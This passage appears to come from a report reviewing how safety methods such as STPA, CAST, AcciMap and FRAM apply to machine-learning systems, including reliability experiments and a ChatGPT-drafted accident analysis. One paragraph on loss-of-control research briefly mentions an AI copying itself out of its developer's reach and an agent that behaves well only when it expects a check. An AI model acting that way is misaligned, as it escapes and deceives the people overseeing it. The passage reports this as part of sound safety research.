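
STPA has four steps. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, draws the control structure, looks for unsafe control actions, and works out scenarios in which each could occur. Analysts use the same concepts in CAST, but to study an accident that has already happened. An STPA analyst has to consider everything that could happen, which makes the list of scenarios much longer, and can't interview people about an accident that hasn't occurred.

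In 2022 few people who worked on machine learning had used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They introduced each person to STPA and to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), an older method in which analysts list the ways each part could fail and score each failure for severity, likelihood and ease of detection. Each introduction took about five minutes and used an example from outside machine learning. The practitioners then discussed how they might apply the method to a system they knew.

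Most welcomed the structure, because their own practice was improvised and varied between teams. They liked that STPA begins with the people affected and what they stand to lose. They had more trouble with the control structure. One research scientist said it was hard to get anyone to write down a model of an entire machine-learning system, and others could not see where to draw the boundary for harms such as environmental damage. An ethicist warned that analysts would have to use stand-ins for social phenomena and that these would be "insufficient". Several asked how either method would work for a model with no defined use, such as a large language model.

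The interviewees had only ten minutes to discuss each method, so their first impressions show how STPA looks to a newcomer, not how well it works. The interviews also took place a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Models with no defined use, then one difficulty among several, are now the norm.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, went further and carried out full analyses. They chose three systems that differ in how they learn and in what people do with them:

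| System | Kind of model | Person's role | Where the analysts got their information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies | Linear regression, a weighted sum of measurements | Clinician makes the decision | A meeting with the developers and a published paper |
| Insulin dosing by an artificial pancreas | Reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour according to rewards | None in routine dosing | Monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months |
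| Images for film storyboards | Generator that turns text into pictures | Artist uses it as a tool | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people |

They found that STPA's concepts and steps apply to all three, but that analysts need to adapt them more for some models than for others. Their guideline for doing so is called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). The differences between models matter for CAST too. Anyone can read the weights in a linear regression and see which measurement raised a baby's score, so an investigator could explain that score, unlike the low score from the forklift's detector. An image generator is opaque, and nobody can list its possible outputs in advance. An analyst who treats "AI" as one kind of component will make the sepsis model seem harder to explain than it is.

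Rismani and colleagues list four benefits of the approach. It can reveal hazards that build up from separate small problems, as the lamps and the threshold did. It also makes analysts state the social factors behind a harm, links each harm to somebody who could reduce it, and supports continued monitoring for new hazards. The analysts drew these conclusions from their own experience of the three cases, which is good evidence that people who know the method can use it, but weaker evidence that a product team would find the same hazards.

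Two papers from 2025 apply the method to more advanced AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* uses as its example a published sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for an AI agent working inside the company that developed it. The analysis lists unsafe control actions and traces some of them to possible causes. The paper concludes that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss, and that language models could do part of the work. That would reduce the labour that critics of STAMP complain about, although somebody would still have to check what the models had left out.

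*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, from December 2025, presents a general framework rather than a study of one product. People use "loss of control" for anything from an AI system that copies itself out of its developer's reach to a slow transfer of decisions from people to machines. The framework describes these as failures in a control structure, so an analyst can ask which controller lost which command or feedback, as with the agent that behaves well only when it expects a check. Like the safety-case study, the framework deals with what could happen, and neither paper can show how many of its scenarios are realistic.

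### An analysis holds only inside its frame

Kroll and colleagues, two of whom (Kroll and Smart) co-wrote the 2022 interview study, think STAMP is a promising tool for AI. But they point out that an analysis is valid only within the frame the analyst draws, and that inside this frame the analyst uses stand-ins for the things that matter. Adding detail does not remove this limit, and they fear it may make matters worse, because people will more easily mistake a completed analysis for proof that the system is safe.

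A CAST diagram with one box for all of OpenAI's agents could look thorough and still omit the messages between them. The model in the overtaking study could have a similar gap. Grabbe and colleagues suggest that developers could cut the cost of testing automated cars by concentrating on the risk functions, and say that testing could probably be reduced to these. Such tests can rule a car out, since a car that cannot reliably observe oncoming traffic should not overtake. But a car could pass every test and still have a fault that the model leaves out. As Kroll and colleagues put it, nobody can establish safety in an absolute sense, only show that a claim of safety is false. Even a year without accidents may mean only that the conditions in which a hazard would cause one have not yet occurred.

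One answer is to assign someone to attack the analysis. Kroll and colleagues recommend critics who look for unsupported assumptions and plausible routes to failure, though they admit that this can become a ritual. Experiments have found that an appointed devil's advocate has limited effect when colleagues know the dissent isn't sincere. Sincere dissent can also fail, as it did when engineers repeatedly warned about launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold and the launch went ahead. A critic therefore needs independence, access to information and some power over the decision.

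Another answer is the assurance case, in which an organisation makes limited claims about a system, attaches evidence to each, and names the people who may challenge or revise them. The forklift's supplier might claim that the detector scores people above 0.80 under the kinds of lamp in its training pictures. A site that buys different lamps can see that this claim no longer applies, which it could not tell from a statement that the detector has passed a hazard analysis.

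Kroll and colleagues also discuss the worry that extra safety controls create new risks by making a system more complex. They adopt Leveson's reply that a control can help when engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model. This is reasonable, but somebody has to update the model whenever the system changes, which is a lot of work if a supplier retrains a component every few weeks.

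These studies leave open whether STAMP's tools need to change for systems that developers specify by example rather than by written rules. PHASE partly answers this, since its three cases suggest that the steps still apply but their details need revision. It does not show how an analyst should state a safety requirement for behaviour that nobody wrote down.

### When people disagree about what counts as a loss

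STPA begins with a list of losses. Engineers developed it in industries where people mostly agree on what counts as a loss, such as a plane crash. Rismani and colleagues observe that many harms from AI are disputed and depend on the setting.

The forklift case has both kinds of loss. Nobody at the warehouse would dispute that an injury is a loss. But the truck's camera also films the staff all day, which workers might count as a loss and managers as security. If the analyst leaves surveillance off the list, later steps will not add it, because every hazard and every unsafe control action has to lead to a listed loss. The analyst might then recommend storing more images so that the supplier can retrain the detector, without anyone having considered the effect on the workers.

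STPA's definition of a loss helps a little. It covers harm to anything a stakeholder values, so the analyst can include privacy, income or fair treatment as well as injury. But it does not specify whose values to include or what to do when they conflict, and the practitioners in Rismani and colleagues' 2022 interviews wanted guidance on both. Rismani and colleagues concluded that neither STPA nor FMEA can determine whether a technology is good for society. In their example, a hazard analysis might make software that classifies people by gender slightly safer, but it could not address the objection that no machine should do this at all.

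Kroll and colleagues propose democratic discussion of what counts as a loss. They cite ORES, a machine-learning system on Wikipedia. Community members could raise problems, adjust settings and relabel the training data, and they corrected many errors this way. But Wikipedia, unlike most companies, had organised the whole project around such participation. A study they cite of the American AI industry found that companies usually consult outsiders late, mainly about commercial matters, and rarely include people who are affected by a product without using it. Warehouse workers who never operate the truck would belong to this last group.

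If discussion doesn't produce agreement, the analyst can still record each disputed loss, note who claims it and who rejects it, and carry it through the remaining steps. A manager who then accepts a risk to the workers' privacy at least does so openly. Recording these disputes takes more time, and a company may not want a record of them in its files.

### Using a hazard analysis after an incident

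The most useful thing an investigator can take from an earlier study is a model of how the system was meant to work, such as an STPA control structure or a FRAM model of normal work. The investigator still needs to check that the model matches the system and conditions on the day of the accident. Grabbe and colleagues modelled a straight road in good weather and say that bends or rain would need a new version. Similarly, a control structure drawn before the warehouse bought its lamps would be out of date by the time the truck struck the worker.

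Reusing a diagram also means reusing its omissions. If the STPA analyst forgot whoever orders the lamps, a CAST analyst who starts from the same diagram will probably forget them too, and the agreement between the two will look like confirmation. It would be safer for investigators to sketch their own structure before opening the old one, and then to question anything that appears in only one of them.

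The scenarios in a hazard analysis are hypotheses, and finding one that fits does not show that it happened. Suppose an earlier analysis had listed "supplier's pictures do not cover the site's lighting" as a possible cause of a failure to detect a person. Investigators would know which test to run, but they would still have to run it, because a dazzled camera could produce the same low score. The list would be stronger evidence that the hazard had been foreseeable, and if the company had written the scenario down and done nothing, investigators could ask why.

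This evidence about how difficult the methods are applies to accident analysis better for some steps than for others. People who could not decide where a machine-learning system ends will have the same trouble when they draw a control structure after an accident. Choosing the losses is easier after an accident, since at least one is obvious when a worker has been injured, but it is still not trivial. The harm from the healthcare algorithm went unnoticed until researchers compared thousands of patients, and someone had to regard unequal treatment as a loss before looking for it.

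Findings from incidents also need to feed back into hazard analyses. When an incident follows a path that the earlier analysis left out, investigators can find out whether the analysts drew the analysis boundary too narrowly, accepted a wrong assumption, or correctly analysed a system that later changed. Each case needs a different correction, which the analysts can make only if they recorded what they left out and why.

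## Whether different analysts reach the same findings

The forklift's supplier could reasonably refuse to change its training if a second analyst, given the same facts, would have blamed only the lamps. A method is reliable if different analysts using it reach the same result, or if one analyst reaches the same result twice. It is valid if its results are correct. Nobody has a complete list of an accident's true causes, so researchers usually test validity by comparing an analysis with one made by experts, or with causes established by later evidence.

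Reliable findings can still be wrong. Everyone who analysed the Tempe crash from the early reports might have agreed that the software identified Herzberg at the third attempt, and all been mistaken. Analysts can also reach different findings without any of them being wrong. If one analyst lists the lamps and another lists the safety rules, both are right about the forklift, but each has missed something.

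### Measuring agreement

The forklift's AcciMap had 11 boxes, which make 55 pairs that an analyst could link. Suppose that analysts A and B each draw 10 arrows, and that 5 of these are the same. Researchers can treat A's map as a prediction of B's and sort the 55 pairs into four groups:

| | B drew the link | B did not draw it |
|---|---|---|
| A drew the link | 5 hits | 5 false alarms |
| A did not draw it | 5 misses | 40 correct rejections |

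Three measures follow from these counts:

- hit rate = hits / (hits + misses) = 5/10 = 0.50
- false alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections) = 5/45 = 0.11
- Matthews correlation coefficient = (5 × 40 − 5 × 5) / √(10 × 10 × 45 × 45) = 0.39

The Matthews coefficient uses all four counts. Its numerator is hits times correct rejections, minus false alarms times misses, and its denominator is calculated from the row and column totals. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Researchers commonly call 0.2 weak, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 strong.

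"False alarm" is a slightly unfair name because neither analyst is the standard, and A's extra arrows may be correct. A large number of correct rejections can also make agreement look stronger than it is. A map with 37 boxes would have 666 possible pairs. With the same 5 hits, 5 misses and 5 false alarms, the false alarm rate would fall below 0.01 and the coefficient would rise to 0.49, although A and B would disagree about as many arrows as before. A low false alarm rate is therefore weak evidence of agreement when a method offers many options that nobody would choose, and the hit rate is usually more informative.

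### An experiment with 30 analysts

In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (*Ergonomics*, 2023), Adam Hulme, Neville Stanton and others used these measures in an experiment on AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, a newer method that links causes to a network of tasks. They did not test FRAM.

The participants worked in safety or human factors, and 30 of them completed both sessions. The paper calls them expert analysts, which overstates their expertise in the methods. Most had a postgraduate degree, but only eight claimed medium or high expertise in AcciMap, two in CAST and none in AcciNet. Each session lasted a day and began with a talk on systems thinking. For each method, participants then received training, practised in small groups by analysing the Herald of Free Enterprise disaster, and spent an hour alone under exam conditions analysing the Tempe crash. They repeated the day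 four weeks later.

The researchers gave participants the causes and asked them only to organise them. For AcciMap, participants placed 37 causes on eight levels and drew links between them. For CAST, participants received a finished control structure and 17 causes, assigned each cause to one of 14 control or feedback links, and then classified the type of failure. The researchers used all 30 participants' results to compare each analyst's two sessions. To compare different analysts, they used the second session of ten participants with substantial work experience.

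These were the typical hit rates:

| Method and step | Same analyst, four weeks apart | Different analysts |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap: placing causes on levels | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| AcciMap: linking causes | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| CAST: assigning causes to control or feedback links | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| CAST: classifying the failure | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| AcciNet: assigning causes to tasks | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet: classifying the failure | 0.56 | 0.44 |

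The researchers had set 0.80 as an acceptable hit rate, and no typical score reached it. AcciMap's links scored lowest. On average, only 36% of the links in an analyst's second map had also appeared in their first. This is a serious weakness because the links turn a list of causes into an explanation.

Analysts agreed with each other most when they used CAST. Its overall Matthews coefficient was 0.49, compared with 0.34 for AcciNet and 0.31 for AcciMap. When analysts repeated their own work, the three methods scored almost equally, between 0.47 and 0.49. The analysts studied the same crash for which Stanton and colleagues had recommended AcciMap.

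CAST's lead is real, but it probably overstates how often analysts using the method would agree. Choosing one of 14 places for a cause is a narrower task than deciding which of 37 causes to connect. Participants also received a finished control structure, so they did not have to make some of the hardest decisions in CAST, such as whether to include whoever ordered the lamps. The researchers accept that the scores would have been lower if participants had built their own structures or had to investigate the crash.

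Oddly, when analysts used CAST to classify failures, they agreed more with one another than with their own earlier work. This may be because the comparison between analysts included only the more experienced people, after their second day of training. More practice might therefore make CAST classifications more consistent. AcciMap's links show no such improvement, but the researchers did not design the experiment to measure the effect of practice.

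The experiment also cannot show whether the analysts would have found the lost tracking history in Uber's software. The official source it cites is the 2018 preliminary report, which came out before the investigators disclosed that fault. If the causes supplied to the analysts were based on that report, a group could have scored a perfect 1.0 and still recommended the wrong repair.

In a companion study, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021) tested validity by comparing participants' analyses with an expert analysis. All three methods showed similar, moderate validity, which the researchers judged unsatisfactory. CAST's greater reliability may therefore not make its findings more accurate. The expert analysis is an imperfect standard, since experts working from incomplete facts can be wrong.

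### Comparisons on accidents without AI

Earlier researchers compared complete analyses of real accidents. Producing a complete analysis is closer to an investigator's work than sorting a supplied list, but it makes the effect of the method harder to separate from the effect of the analyst.

*Systems-based accident analysis methods* (Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter, 2012) compared three analyses of the drowning of six students and their teacher on a guided walk through the Mangatepopo gorge. One analyst applied AcciMap, another STAMP, and a third HFACS, the aviation scheme for classifying causes. The theories behind all three methods treat an accident as the product of a complex system, but the analyses differed significantly. Some of the differences may have come from the analysts rather than the methods. The researchers recommended a modified AcciMap with lists of failure types for each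 field, which would give analysts a common vocabulary.

*Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) examines a 2007 train derailment at Grayrigg, in northern England, that killed one passenger. The train ran over a set of points (movable rails that divert trains) whose supporting bars had failed. A manager had forgotten to inspect the points five days earlier.

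Underwood analysed the derailment with STAMP and with a model used by Australian transport investigators. The Australian model develops the "Swiss cheese" idea, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up. Waterson made the AcciMap. All three analyses connected the failed points and the missed inspection to the way Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, managed maintenance. The methods differed more in what they made visible:

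| | AcciMap | STAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the railway | Partly implied by the levels | Drawn as a control structure |
| Missing feedback to managers | Not shown on the diagram | Examined for each controller |
| What the official report could not supply | Anything for the government level | Whether changes at Network Rail had raised the risk over time |
| Presentation | One diagram | Several documents |
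| Time taken | About half as long as STAMP | About twice as long as AcciMap |

The agreement about causes is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because both researchers used the same official report, then reviewed each other's work and discussed differences until they agreed. This is a sensible way to produce a good analysis, but it removes the disagreements that must be counted to test reliability.

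Underwood and Waterson rated STAMP's reliability as moderate and AcciMap's as low, partly because AcciMap came with less practical guidance. They acknowledged that this judgement was subjective, but the *Ergonomics* experiment later supported it to some extent. They also described decisions on which two careful analysts could easily differ. The official report often did not specify which part of Network Rail's management had contributed, so it was hard to choose a level on the AcciMap. In STAMP, it was sometimes hard to separate the reason for an unsafe decision from the context in which it was made.

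The sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol allows a more direct comparison, because two published studies analysed it with AcciMap and two with STAMP. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared the causes each study identified. These overlapped by 65% between the two STAMP studies, 38% between the two AcciMap studies, and as little as 8% between studies using different methods.

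The 8% is better evidence of how differently the two methods describe an accident than of validity, which Filho and colleagues use it to measure. One method can identify a missing feedback channel and the other a poor management decision, and both findings can be correct. With only two studies per method, STAMP's higher figure could reflect two teams that happened to think alike.

Counting the overlap also takes judgement, because somebody has to decide when two differently worded causes are the same. Filho, Jun and Waterson (2017) had earlier reported 61% for STAMP and 31% for AcciMap in *Four studies, two methods and one accident*. The two papers, by the same researchers, rank the methods in the same order, but their figures differ by several points.

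Analysts seem to agree less about causes further from the accident. According to *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Igene, Johnson and Long (2022) had three teams apply AcciMap to a healthcare case. The teams agreed more about physical events and the people directly involved than about organisational causes, and they drew 15, 31 and 21 links. AcciMap is valuable largely because it includes these higher-level causes, so a company or regulator has most reason to ask for a second analysis of them.

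### Evidence about FRAM

The experiment did not include FRAM, which is a large gap because FRAM analysts make many choices on which they could differ. They choose the functions, decide which ones count as background, and judge how much each output varies. Hollnagel's software can check whether the functions connect, but not whether another analyst would have chosen the same ones.

Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler (2022), in *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*, proposed a formal way to test FRAM models and applied part of it to a model of overtaking. They used signal detection theory to compare the model's predictions with what happened in a driving simulator, and found that the model had limited predictive validity. This result concerns a single model and does not show whether two analysts would build the same model after an accident.

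*A Standardised Reporting System for FRAM* proposes a reporting tool to help analysts apply the method more consistently. It also describes how some analysts use FRAM to build computational models, while others use it to write narrative accounts of how functions interact. A common report format would make their work easier to compare, but analysts building a model would still look for different facts from those writing a narrative.

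### When a language model drafts the analysis

Language models could reduce the work these methods require, and might make the results more uniform. In *Air Accident Analysis with AI*, Fowler, de Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior (2025) used ChatGPT 3.5 to analyse the 1990 accident on British Airways flight 5390, in which a windscreen blew out after maintenance staff had fitted it with the wrong bolts. The accident did not involve AI.

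Fowler and colleagues told the model to act as an expert in aviation accidents and took it through nine steps of CAST. They checked its answers against the official report and a television documentary. They accepted its answer unchanged for one step, the safety constraints, and added to or corrected its answers for seven. In a table, they report that they did the remaining step, the control structure, entirely themselves, but in the body of the paper they describe this as partial intervention.

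The model's mistakes were not all of one kind:

- Its first control structure covered only maintenance technicians and their procedures. It added the airline's quality control and the aviation authority after the researchers widened the request.
- It left out air traffic control, then put it below the aircraft's crew in a later version.
- It gave a part number that differed from the one in the official report.
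- Its AcciMap text needed no correction, but its diagrams misplaced the actors and connections. A second diagram was still superficial.

In the step that Fowler and colleagues accepted, the model listed 13 "constraints", including refresher training, regular audits and second-person checks. In Leveson's terms, these are mostly ways of enforcing a constraint such as "the windscreen must stay in place under cabin pressure". An analyst who starts with a list of remedies may recommend them without asking whether they address what went wrong.

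ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, so its poor diagrams are weak evidence about what models can draw in 2026. The choice of accident would still be a problem with a newer model. Flight 5390 has an official report and plenty of coverage online, which the researchers point out makes the facts easier to verify. They did not test the model on an accident whose causes were still uncertain, where an investigator would most want help. They also made the AcciMap in the same conversation as the CAST analysis, so the earlier prompts may have improved the AcciMap.

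The study does not measure reliability, because the researchers did not compare repeated runs of the same analysis. A model could also give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Ten investigators who started from one model's draft might agree closely because they repeated the same omission, such as a missing air traffic controller. Investigators should sketch their own structure before they read the draft, as they should before reading an old hazard analysis.

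### Why a learned component may widen disagreement

Analysts may disagree more when an accident involves a learned component. This is an inference, because none of these studies varied how much analysts knew about machine learning. The *Ergonomics* experiment used a crash involving automated driving, but it supplied the causes, which left much less room for such knowledge to affect the findings.

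The clearest support comes from studies of the Sewol ferry accident. Filho and colleagues concluded in 2017 that each study's recommendations "reflect the focus and knowledge of the analyst". If this also holds for AI-involved incidents, analysts from different fields could investigate different causes of the forklift's low score. A lighting engineer might look for glare in the camera, a warehouse safety officer might ask why the worker was crossing there, and a machine-learning engineer might ask which lamps appeared in the training pictures.

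None of the three methods supplies a list of machine-learning causes that would prompt every analyst to ask about the training pictures. CAST's categories of control and feedback failure can include a training problem, but only if the analyst recognises it. Two CAST analysts could also classify the same fault differently if one draws the detector as part of the controller and the other draws it as a sensor. A researcher comparing their classifications would count a miss and a false alarm, even though both analysts found that the detector scored the worker too low.

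Analysts will probably be less consistent about the links between causes than about the causes themselves. Even when AcciMap analysts were given the causes of a crash, they often failed to reproduce their own links. Few analysts will be able to retrain a detector to test whether its training images led to a low score, so they will have to rely on what they know about similar systems, and some will know very little.

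A list of machine-learning causes would probably make analysts' findings more consistent, but might not produce close agreement. CAST already has a list of failure types, but participants often classified the same failure differently a month later. The new list would need clear definitions and examples, and analysts would need practice with it.

A learned component could also make some disputes easier to settle, because analysts can test it directly, which they can rarely do with claims about a manager's motives. If two analysts disagree about whether the lamps mattered, they can test the detector under both kinds of lamp, provided the supplier has kept the version in use at the time.

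Analysts who know little about machine learning might agree closely because they all stop at the same shallow finding, such as "detector misses person". An experiment could test this by giving the same full case file, without a list of causes, to analysts with and without machine-learning experience. The researchers would need to count both how often the analysts in each group agreed and how many asked about the training data.
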